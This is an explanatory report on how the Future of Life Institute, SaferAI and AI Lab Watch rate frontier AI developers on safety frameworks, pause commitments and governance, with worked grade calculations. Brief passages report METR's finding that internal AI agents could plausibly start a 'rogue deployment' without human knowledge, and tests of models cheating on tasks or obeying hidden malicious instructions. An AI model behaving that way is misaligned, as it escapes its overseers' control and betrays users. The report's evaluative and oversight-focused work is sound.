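# What outside safety ratings show about AI developers that lag

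## Who rates AI developers on safety, and what they look for

AI safety ratings are published comparisons of how well the developers of the most capable AI models guard against severe harm from them. A developer is a company that trains and releases its own advanced general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Raters are most concerned about large harms that mostly haven't happened yet: a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, or escaping the control of the people running it. Since 2024, the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and a one-man project called AI Lab Watch, all outside the industry, have done most of the grading. Some developers repeatedly rank near the bottom of their tables.

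### The documents and tests behind a rating

Much of what raters examine starts from a company's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks, at what point it acts on the results, and what it then does. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* why companies should write such a policy before anything has gone wrong. Industries like aviation learned safety gradually from accidents, but AI companies may not get that chance, because some AI harms could be irreversible or global, and a model's abilities may jump before anyone has built the safeguards.

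A framework depends on its thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) as predefined notions of risk that show when a company must do more to avoid an unacceptable outcome. Most companies use capability thresholds, which name something a model can do. Few have tried risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of harm.

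One example is OpenAI's framework, which METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, compares with eleven others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI then may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must apply security controls during development. A higher level, "Critical", includes a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards while developing such a model, whether or not it plans a release. Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement, and Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint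 about most of the frameworks they read.

Companies use dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. These test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons, cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Testers may ask the model long biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts. A more demanding method, the human uplift trial, is a controlled experiment that measures how much further people get with the model than without it. Evaluation results depend heavily on how much effort testers put into drawing out the model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous requests will look harmless on a weapons test unless testers use a version that does not refuse and give it suitable tools. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a separate indicator for how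 openly companies describe their elicitation. Its reviewers also found that none of the nine companies in the Index had run human uplift trials on the flagship model under review.

Companies usually report their test results in a model card, also called a system card, which they publish with a particular model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. A framework is a company's promise about all its future models, and the card helps outsiders check whether the company kept that promise for this one.

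In external testing, people outside the company test the model before or after release. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how those companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Few outside tests involve this much access. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were wary of testers who take money from the developer, as happens at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also noted that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

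A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. In December 2025 METR compared twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting release in nine and for halting development in eight. The leading companies have since retreated from their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took this retreat as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement. The retreat has also reduced the leading companies' advantage when raters score pause commitments.

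Safety frameworks change so often that a rating makes sense only with a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from one dated September 2023 to version 3.4, and five of them are from February 2026 or later.

### The promise made in Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote safety frameworks unprompted in 2023, but before May 2024 most companies without a framework had not promised to write one. That changed on 21 May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them all. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu in China.

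The sixteen companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, made promises that outsiders can check, at least in part. Each company agreed to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe the steps it would take to stay below them. The companies also made a pause commitment. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring the risk under the threshold.

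The commitments are voluntary. Companies can change their approach if they give public reasons, and can withhold details that would increase risk or disclose too much sensitive commercial information. Still, some companies that later ranked low publicly supported the agreement on the day it was made. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called AI safety a "crucial responsibility". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

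Four more companies later joined the commitments. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists additions on 7 February 2025, days before the French summit where the frameworks were due. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that rhetoric at that summit focused more on AI's benefits than its risks.

Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Mistral, Zhipu, 01.AI, Minimax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. METR also leaves IBM and Samsung out of the twelve, because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, are on neither list because they never signed. A rater can fairly say that Mistral missed a deadline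 it had accepted, but not that DeepSeek did.

Publishing a framework is also no longer purely voluntary, and Stelling and colleagues point to two laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

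### Three raters

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that says it aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its AI Safety Index grades companies from A to F on areas including testing, safety frameworks, governance, whistleblower protection and the harms their products have already caused. The Institute lists the first edition under November 2024. The fourth, Summer 2026, came out in July 2026 and used evidence up to 3 June, with grades given by a panel of seven outside experts. The Institute has its own views on how AI should develop, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

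SaferAI, a research and governance non-profit, rates only the published frameworks. It began publishing ratings in 2024 and last updated them in July 2026. Its researchers take practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance and estimate what percentage of each a company has committed to in writing. The study by Stelling and colleagues is the fullest account of this work and covers twelve frameworks, with 65 criteria for each.

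AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it in 2024 without funding or institutional backing. He listed actions AI companies should take to avert catastrophe and scored each company on whether it took them. He stopped updating the site in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models or the retreat from pause commitments in 2026.

The three raters are less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the section on frameworks in its Index, though its own panel does the scoring. The Institute also uses Stein-Perlman's record of the safety research that companies publish. So when the Index and SaferAI agree about a company's framework, that is weaker confirmation than if the two had worked independently.

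Other outside measures are narrower. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores only what companies disclose about their models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, but notes that the researchers changed the criteria in between. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes a tracker run by the security startup Gray Swan, which tests the models directly for faults such as cheating on assigned tasks or obeying hidden malicious instructions. A company could do well on these tests without having a policy for a dangerous model.

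### Nine developers and four explanations

The Summer 2026 Index covers nine developers. The Future of Life Institute chose them largely for their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of model quality, and their continued investment in advanced models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

| Developer | Owner and country | Models | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published framework, June 2026 |
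|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent, United States | Claude | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Independent, United States | GPT | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, United States (based in London) | Gemini | Yes, as Google | Yes |
| Meta | Listed company, United States | Muse, earlier Llama | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX, United States | Grok | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Independent, France | Mistral Large | Yes | No |
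| DeepSeek | Offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, China | DeepSeek V series | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group, China | Qwen | No | No |
| Z.ai | Independent, China | GLM | Yes, as Zhipu | No |

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, appears as SpaceXAI in some sources from 2026. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, is now called Z.ai.

SaferAI can only score companies that have a framework document, so its 2025 study has no entry for Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai. The Index grades all nine companies, and gives a grade for frameworks even to those without one. Both approaches rely on what companies choose to make public, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

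Some of these developers have scored well below the leading group in several ratings or several editions. If at least part of the gap is real, and the lagging developers do take fewer precautions than Anthropic or OpenAI, there are four competing explanations. First, a company's leaders may think the danger is unreal or remote and see little point in guarding against it. Second, they may acknowledge the danger but be unwilling to spend the money, accept delays or lose ground to competitors. Third, the company may object to the safeguards on principle, for instance because it believes that anyone should be free to download and alter a powerful model. Fourth, whatever its leaders believe, the company may have no team, owner or procedure to carry the safeguards out.

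Comments from the Index's reviewers suggest more than one reason why developers lag on safety. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays the most severe risks and sometimes dismisses them, which sounds like disbelief in those risks. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which sounds like weak organisation, although a company that doubted the danger would also have little reason to hire one.

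## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into grades

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index give each company a letter grade in six domains. The Future of Life Institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get the company's overall grade. The result also depends on which companies the Institute includes, what evidence its staff collect and how each reviewer weighs it. For the Summer 2026 edition, this work ran from April to July.

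### Choosing the companies and the indicators

The Future of Life Institute chose companies partly by their position on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in research, as it had done for Meta in the previous edition. Mistral is new to this edition, which also introduced a rule that at least one company must come from Europe. DeepSeek and Mistral received the two lowest scores, so the selection rules partly determined which companies are at the bottom of the table.

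An indicator is one item of evidence about a company, such as whether it runs human uplift trials. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition. When the Future of Life Institute set out its criteria in 2025, it wanted indicators that reveal real differences between companies, favour what companies do over what they promise, and have enough public evidence behind them. The need for public evidence leaves gaps. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the company's safeguards. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on preventing such theft, so the Index has no indicator for that spending.

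| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations; human uplift trials; external testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on public safety tests; watermarks on AI-generated content; military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks; who is responsible for them |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling future AI; published safety research |
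| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions given to a model; signing the Seoul commitments; positions on AI safety laws |

Risk assessment covers only tests that a company has run on its current flagship model, which was Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and GPT-5.5 for OpenAI. Promises about testing belong under safety frameworks. Current harms covers how models behave on standard tests and what damage people have reported from the company's products. Existential safety covers plans and research meant to keep future, more capable AI under human control.

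### What the reviewers get to read

The Institute's staff gather most of the evidence from public sources: model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, testimony to governments and news reports. They prefer a company's own documents, but use investigative journalism for practices that companies have kept quiet about. They can't check what companies say about themselves, so they assume that official reports are true.

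To fill some of the gaps, the Institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026. Nearly half of the questions concern whistleblowing policies, which few companies publish. Others cover external testing, models used only inside the company, and safety teams. This time the Institute also asked companies to describe their ties to each outside tester, including money, governance and commercial dependence, so reviewers could judge how independent the testing was.

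Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered both surveys in 2025.

Answering the survey helps a company because participation is one of the ten indicators on information sharing and the answers give reviewers something to grade. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, it still received the highest assessment of any company for governance quality because it had described its policy in detail in the survey.

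Staff put everything they find on grading sheets, with an entry for each company under each indicator. For example, the entry on Anthropic's biology and chemistry tests records that Anthropic tested the same version of Opus 4.7 that it released, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. The entry also lists five kinds of test, one of which involved nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, and gives page numbers in the system card.

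xAI's entry is much shorter. It lists five areas of testing for Grok 4.1 and notes that xAI's model card assigns the model no risk level. For Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral the entry is "Not Mentioned". Z.ai had published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find security flaws in real software, but staff noted that Z.ai did not present this as risk assessment. A published test result therefore doesn't automatically count as evidence of caution.

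For each domain, the sheets also include staff summaries of the relevant parts of the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and Chinese regulation. They cover Chinese regulation because companies in China deal with mandatory filings, official standards and draft rules more than with voluntary pledges. The Institute says it is not obvious which kind of rule companies are more likely to follow. The legal material doesn't set the grades, and reviewers may use it as they see fit.

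### Seven reviewers who set their own weights

The Future of Life Institute names its seven reviewers, who are volunteers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Sharon Li of Wisconsin-Madison and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal are machine learning researchers. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Yi Zeng is a professor at Renmin University and founded an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

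The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded only the domains that fit their expertise, giving every company a letter from A+ to F in each. Reviewers are supposed to judge a company's practice against absolute standards rather than against its rivals, so all nine companies could fail the same domain.

Reviewers read all the evidence for a domain and give the domain a single letter grade, rather than scoring each indicator. They decide how much weight each indicator deserves. In Summer 2025, one reviewer gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks when grading safety frameworks, reasoning that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. A reviewer who cared more about how well companies identify risks could have given a different grade based on the same evidence.

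This freedom also affects which facts count against which company. Military use became an indicator in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on it. In their comments, the reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. They also handled missing evidence differently. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation.

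The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping the grades consistent. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave a B and others a D.

### A worked example

The Institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0, a C is 2.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is zero. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The Institute averages the reviewers' numbers to get a score for each domain, takes an unweighted average of the six domain scores, and converts the result back into a letter.

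The index always rounds down, giving a company the highest letter grade whose value its score has reached. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, even though 2.66 is much closer to 2.7 than to 2.3, where a C+ starts.

The Summer 2026 report gives each company's overall score to two decimals, but its domain results only as letter grades. Recalculating the overall score from those grades gives a different number.

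| Domain | Anthropic | Z.ai | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C- (1.7) | F (0) |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | F (0) | F (0) |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| **Average of the letters** | 2.55 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
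| **Published score** | 2.66 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| **Published grade** | C+ | D- | F |

Anthropic's letter grades average 2.55, which is 0.11 below its published score. For xAI the gap is 0.20. Both averages are too low because the Institute rounds each domain score down to a letter. Companies near the bottom lose more, since an F covers everything from zero up to 0.7. Based on its letters alone, xAI's true average could be anywhere from 0.45 to just under 0.95, and the upper half of that range would have earned it a D-.

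Averaging the domain letter grades can put companies in the wrong order. Alibaba Cloud's letters average 0.68 and Z.ai's average 0.57, yet Z.ai's published overall score is 0.01 higher. For Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the domain scores as decimals, and their average matches the overall score. Anthropic's six scores (3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 1.22, 2.82 and 3.74), for example, average 2.67, which is the overall score the Institute gave it.

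The overall letters need the same caution. The scores behind xAI's F and Z.ai's D- differ by only 0.23, less than one step on the letter scale. xAI missed a D- by 0.05, about what it would have gained from a grade one step higher in a single domain. Z.ai got a better letter than xAI only in current harms, where reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. xAI got better letters in risk assessment and safety frameworks, so the overall grades don't show that Z.ai is more careful in every area.

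Letter grades can be just as misleading about small changes over time. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in Winter 2025 to 2.28 in Summer 2026, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. (The 2.28 appears as a C+ in one place in the text of the Summer 2026 report, but as a C in the report's score table and on the Future of Life Institute's website.) Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C.

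Suppose three reviewers grade a domain, the minimum that the Institute required in Winter 2025. If one marks a company down from a B to a B-, the domain score falls by 0.1 and the overall score by about 0.017. Two such changes would account for OpenAI's whole drop of 0.03. Two reviewers had left the panel since Winter 2025 and one had joined, which could easily explain a change of that size. OpenAI's lower letter grade is therefore very weak evidence that its safety practice got worse.

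Bigger drops are harder to attribute to reviewers' moods. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. If moods alone had caused that drop, reviewers would have had to mark xAI more than one and a half grade steps lower on average across all six domains.

### What equal weights imply

Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so the four existential safety indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one on existential safety would be worth about 4.2% of the score and each one on information sharing about 1.7%. Publishing research on how to control advanced AI would then count two and a half times as much as signing the Seoul commitments.

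The Institute singles out existential safety because, it argues, planning for such risks has become urgent and the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address it. A reader who thinks the danger is remote would give the domain less weight.

Including existential safety lowers all the grades and makes the gap between the leaders and the rest look somewhat smaller. The leaders' scores fall most because every company does badly in this domain, and the leaders have higher grades in the others. Without it, Anthropic's Winter 2025 score would have been 2.96 instead of 2.67, a B- instead of a C+. xAI's would have risen only from 1.17 to 1.33, from a D to a D+.

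Equal weights also mean that moving an indicator from one domain to another can change its importance. In Summer 2025, lobbying on AI safety laws was one of five indicators under governance and accountability, and the reviewers treated it as a significant factor. Since Winter 2025, the Institute has covered companies' stance on regulation under information sharing, where it is one of ten indicators. The topic's average share of the overall score has fallen from 3.3% to 1.7%, although the Institute never announced that it had become less important.

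### Four editions, four slightly different tests

The Institute announced the first edition on 11 December 2024 in a press release, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024). Each later edition has covered one more company than the last.

| Edition | Companies | Newly added | Reviewers | Changes to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | | 7 | |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | DeepSeek | 6 | Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh out, Dylan Hadfield-Menell in |
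| Winter 2025 | 8 | Alibaba Cloud | 8 | Sharon Li and Yi Zeng in |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | Mistral | 7 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman out, Robert Trager in |

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and all six have stayed in the Index since. Of the seven original reviewers listed on that edition's page, only Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have graded every edition.

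The grade scale has stayed the same, but the indicators have changed. The Summer 2025 edition had 33. For Winter 2025, the Institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack, because nobody could repeat them on newer models, and replaced them with a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It also added three indicators on whether companies had joined public commitments, for a total of 35. The two indicators added in 2026, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use, both fall under current harms.

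The effect of these changes on any one grade is hard to isolate. Current harms now includes lawsuits and military contracts as well as test scores, so a company's grade there could fall between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 even if its models' behavior did not change.

The Future of Life Institute also changed how it assesses Chinese companies. In Summer 2025 it conceded that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Zhipu and DeepSeek, since it rewards self-regulation and openness, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. In response, it added summaries of Chinese law to the grading sheets in the next edition, Winter 2025. Zhipu's score rose from 0.62 to 1.12 in that edition, and DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. Both fell in Summer 2026, to 0.88 and 0.47, although the grading sheets still included the summaries. The summaries may have helped in Winter 2025,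 but two new reviewers, one based in Beijing, joined the panel in the same edition, and the published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

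## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch calculate their percentages

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, unlike the Future of Life Institute, publish the individual scores and weights behind their ratings. Anyone can check how a company got its percentage and see how much it would change if a rater had scored one item differently.

### Risk tolerance and if-then rules

SaferAI borrows a sequence of risk-management steps from older high-risk industries. The first is to set a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI prefers the tolerance to be a number, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

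A company can't measure that chance directly each time it trains a model, so it needs measurable substitutes. Key risk indicators show how dangerous a model may be. For AI companies the main one is the model's ability, for instance its score on a test of hacking skill. Key control indicators, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, show how well the safeguards work. The company then links the two with if-then rules. If a model passes a set level on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set level on the control indicator. The company should also be able to show that each pair of levels keeps the remaining risk below its tolerance.

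Google DeepMind's framework has a roughly similar rule for models that could give people meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It calls for protecting their weights at about the second of the security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. A system at that level can probably stop most professional hackers who make a moderate effort. RAND considers such a hacker about as capable as one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind half marks for having a measurable security threshold, because RAND puts a figure on the attacker's budget but not on the chance of stopping the attack.

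When SaferAI launched its ratings in 2024, it argued that a company that sets a capability threshold has already chosen a risk tolerance, even if it doesn't say so. Suppose two people disagree about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. One fears a scenario that would kill more than a million people. The other puts its probability at 5% and finds that acceptable. More testing won't settle their argument, because they disagree about how much risk to accept. If the company wrote down its risk tolerance, critics could at least challenge it.

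SaferAI concedes that estimating these probabilities is hard and that researchers have published little on how to do it. It responds that the nuclear industry's first estimates were also poor, and improved because publishing them invited criticism. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because nuclear engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, and there is no similar record of AI-assisted pandemics.

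### From 65 criteria to one percentage

SaferAI's researchers turned this approach into 65 criteria in four groups, called dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score.

| Dimension | What a company should put in writing | An example criterion, with its share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Which risks it watches, how it looks for new ones, and how each could lead to harm | Covering the main risks in the research literature (5%) |
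| Risk analysis and evaluation | Its risk tolerance, indicators and thresholds | Halting work if safeguards fall short (3.25%) |
| Risk treatment | Its security, its safeguards, and how it checks that they work | Precise security measures for every threshold (2.6%) |
| Risk governance | Who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits them | Internal audits of AI decisions (2.5%) |

The researchers set the weights by their own view of what matters for managing risk, and some of them are surprising. Covering the main risks in the literature counts for 5% of the total, while promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference counts for less than 0.2%. All twelve companies scored zero on that promise, which lowered each company's total by less than 0.2 percentage points.

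SaferAI gives a company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company's framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wants to separate companies that have written nothing from those that have written almost nothing. A firm promise such as "we will" earns more than a hedged one such as "we may consider". On some criteria a company can also earn marks through outside checks. For security, SaferAI scores both the company's own plans and its arrangements for independent verification, and uses the higher score.

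SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, making 780 judgements in all. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. For each judgement, SaferAI published its reasoning and any relevant quotations from the company's framework, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can find the text SaferAI relied on. The published explanations, which often include advice on how to improve, total more than 100,000 words, or roughly 130 per judgement.

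SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third with 24%. Even if SaferAI scored G42 fairly, the company had help from people who knew what would score well, so its score deserves more suspicion than the others.

### One criterion, two companies

One of the 65 criteria covers whether a company will stop work on a model if its safeguards aren't good enough. For full marks, the company must promise to pause until they are. It must also explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model it had already released.

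Meta scored 50%. Its framework says that if a model reaches the "critical" threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk, "we will stop development". Under the framework, Meta would first reduce the risk as far as possible, then investigate whether anything else would prevent the model from causing a catastrophe. If not, it would not develop the model further until it had found adequate safeguards. SaferAI took off marks because Meta gives little detail on how it would halt development and doesn't explain how it would withdraw a released model. SaferAI suggests the second gap reflects Meta's practice of releasing model weights, which a company can't take back once people have downloaded them.

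Google DeepMind scored 10%. Its framework allows external releases and large internal ones only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. This implies that a model with an inadequate safety case would stay unreleased. But Google DeepMind doesn't explicitly commit to pausing development, and SaferAI wants companies to make that commitment so that they have less room to decide otherwise later.

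The criterion makes up 20% of a group of criteria, which makes up 65% of its dimension, which makes up 25% of the total, so it counts for 3.25% of the total. It adds about 1.6 points to Meta's total and about 0.3 to Google DeepMind's. This difference of 1.3 points is bigger than the gap between their totals, which are 21% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind, so Google DeepMind would have finished slightly ahead with Meta's score on this criterion. A more generous scorer might have given Google DeepMind 25% for the implied halt on releases, and even that would have closed most of the gap.

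Meta's 50% is also less impressive than it looks. Meta places a model at the critical threshold only if it "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta might never have to keep its promise. Google DeepMind also allows comparisons with rivals' models, and SaferAI marked it down for this under a different criterion.

The published arithmetic also has small errors. Meta scored 50%, 0% and 25% on the three criteria for risk indicators, which have weights of 45%, 45% and 10%. The weighted average is 25%, but SaferAI's table lists 33%. Correcting this would lower Meta's total by about 0.4 points. A one-point difference between two companies on this scale doesn't mean much.

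### Low totals and the peer ceiling

In the latest version of SaferAI's study, the totals run from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI describes its criteria as an aspiration, based on industries that have had decades to develop their practices, so the totals aren't comparable to exam marks. On some criteria, such as stating a risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity, every company scored zero.

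A fairer yardstick is the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among rated companies on every criterion. SaferAI calculates it by combining the highest score on each criterion using the usual weights.

For example, the oversight part of the governance dimension has two equally weighted criteria. One is whether a board committee oversees risk decisions, and the other is whether a body outside the board does so.

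| | Board committee | Body outside the board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Peer ceiling | 90% | 75% | 83% |

Anthropic has a trust that oversees the company from outside the board, while OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean developer, describe strong board committees. A company with both would score 83%, well above any real company. Across all 65 criteria, a company that adopted the best practices its competitors have already put in writing would score 54%, three times the median.

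The ceiling probably makes the industry look a little better than it is. Scoring one company too generously on one criterion raises the ceiling, while scoring a company too harshly mostly has no effect. SaferAI also can't tell whether a practice that suits one company would work at another. And a company that copied its competitors' best paragraphs would score 54% even if it had not hired anyone to carry them out.

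### Why the 2024 ratings don't compare with later ones

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, scored companies from 0 to 5. TIME covered them in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Anthropic scored highest, SaferAI labelled OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI came last with 0. Multiplying these scores by 20 doesn't make them comparable with SaferAI's later percentages, because SaferAI changed more than the scale.

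| | October 2024 | July 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0 to 5 | 0 to 100% |
| Evidence | All public documents, including model cards and research papers | The safety framework only |
| Areas scored | Identifying risks, setting and analysing a tolerance, reducing risks | The same areas, plus governance |
| Companies | Six, including Mistral | Only companies with a published framework |

SaferAI rated companies only on their frameworks, partly because a framework is a promise about the future, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic published work in 2022 on open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find unexpected dangers. If the practice isn't in Anthropic's current framework, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it. Counting every publication would also favour big companies that publish a lot.

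The change hurt companies whose research was better than their promises. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments. The research would have counted under the 2024 rules, so the new rules may explain much of the drop, though not necessarily all of it. Google DeepMind has also weakened its framework since the first version, and no longer commits to a fixed schedule for testing its models, for example.

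SaferAI has kept its method fixed since July 2025 so that it can track changes, which makes percentages from then on easier to compare. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes an early version of the percentages, with a best score of 35% and a ceiling of 53%, while the latest version of the study has 34% and 54%. Small shifts like these don't necessarily mean that a company changed its framework, because SaferAI rechecks all companies' scores for consistency when one of them updates its own.

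A developer's total can also stay the same while its scores on individual criteria change. When Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0, it removed several details that outsiders could have checked. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that speed up AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example, while version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Version 3.0 also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's scores on the affected criteria, but the total was 20% in both July 2025 and the latest study.

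The study scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so it does not reflect a much bigger change in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its binding pause commitment.

### AI Lab Watch's seven categories

Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch instead scored companies on the actions he wanted them to take. He grouped these actions into seven categories and estimated how far each company had gone in each. He weighted each category by how important he thought it was for safety at the time and by how informative its criteria are about a company.

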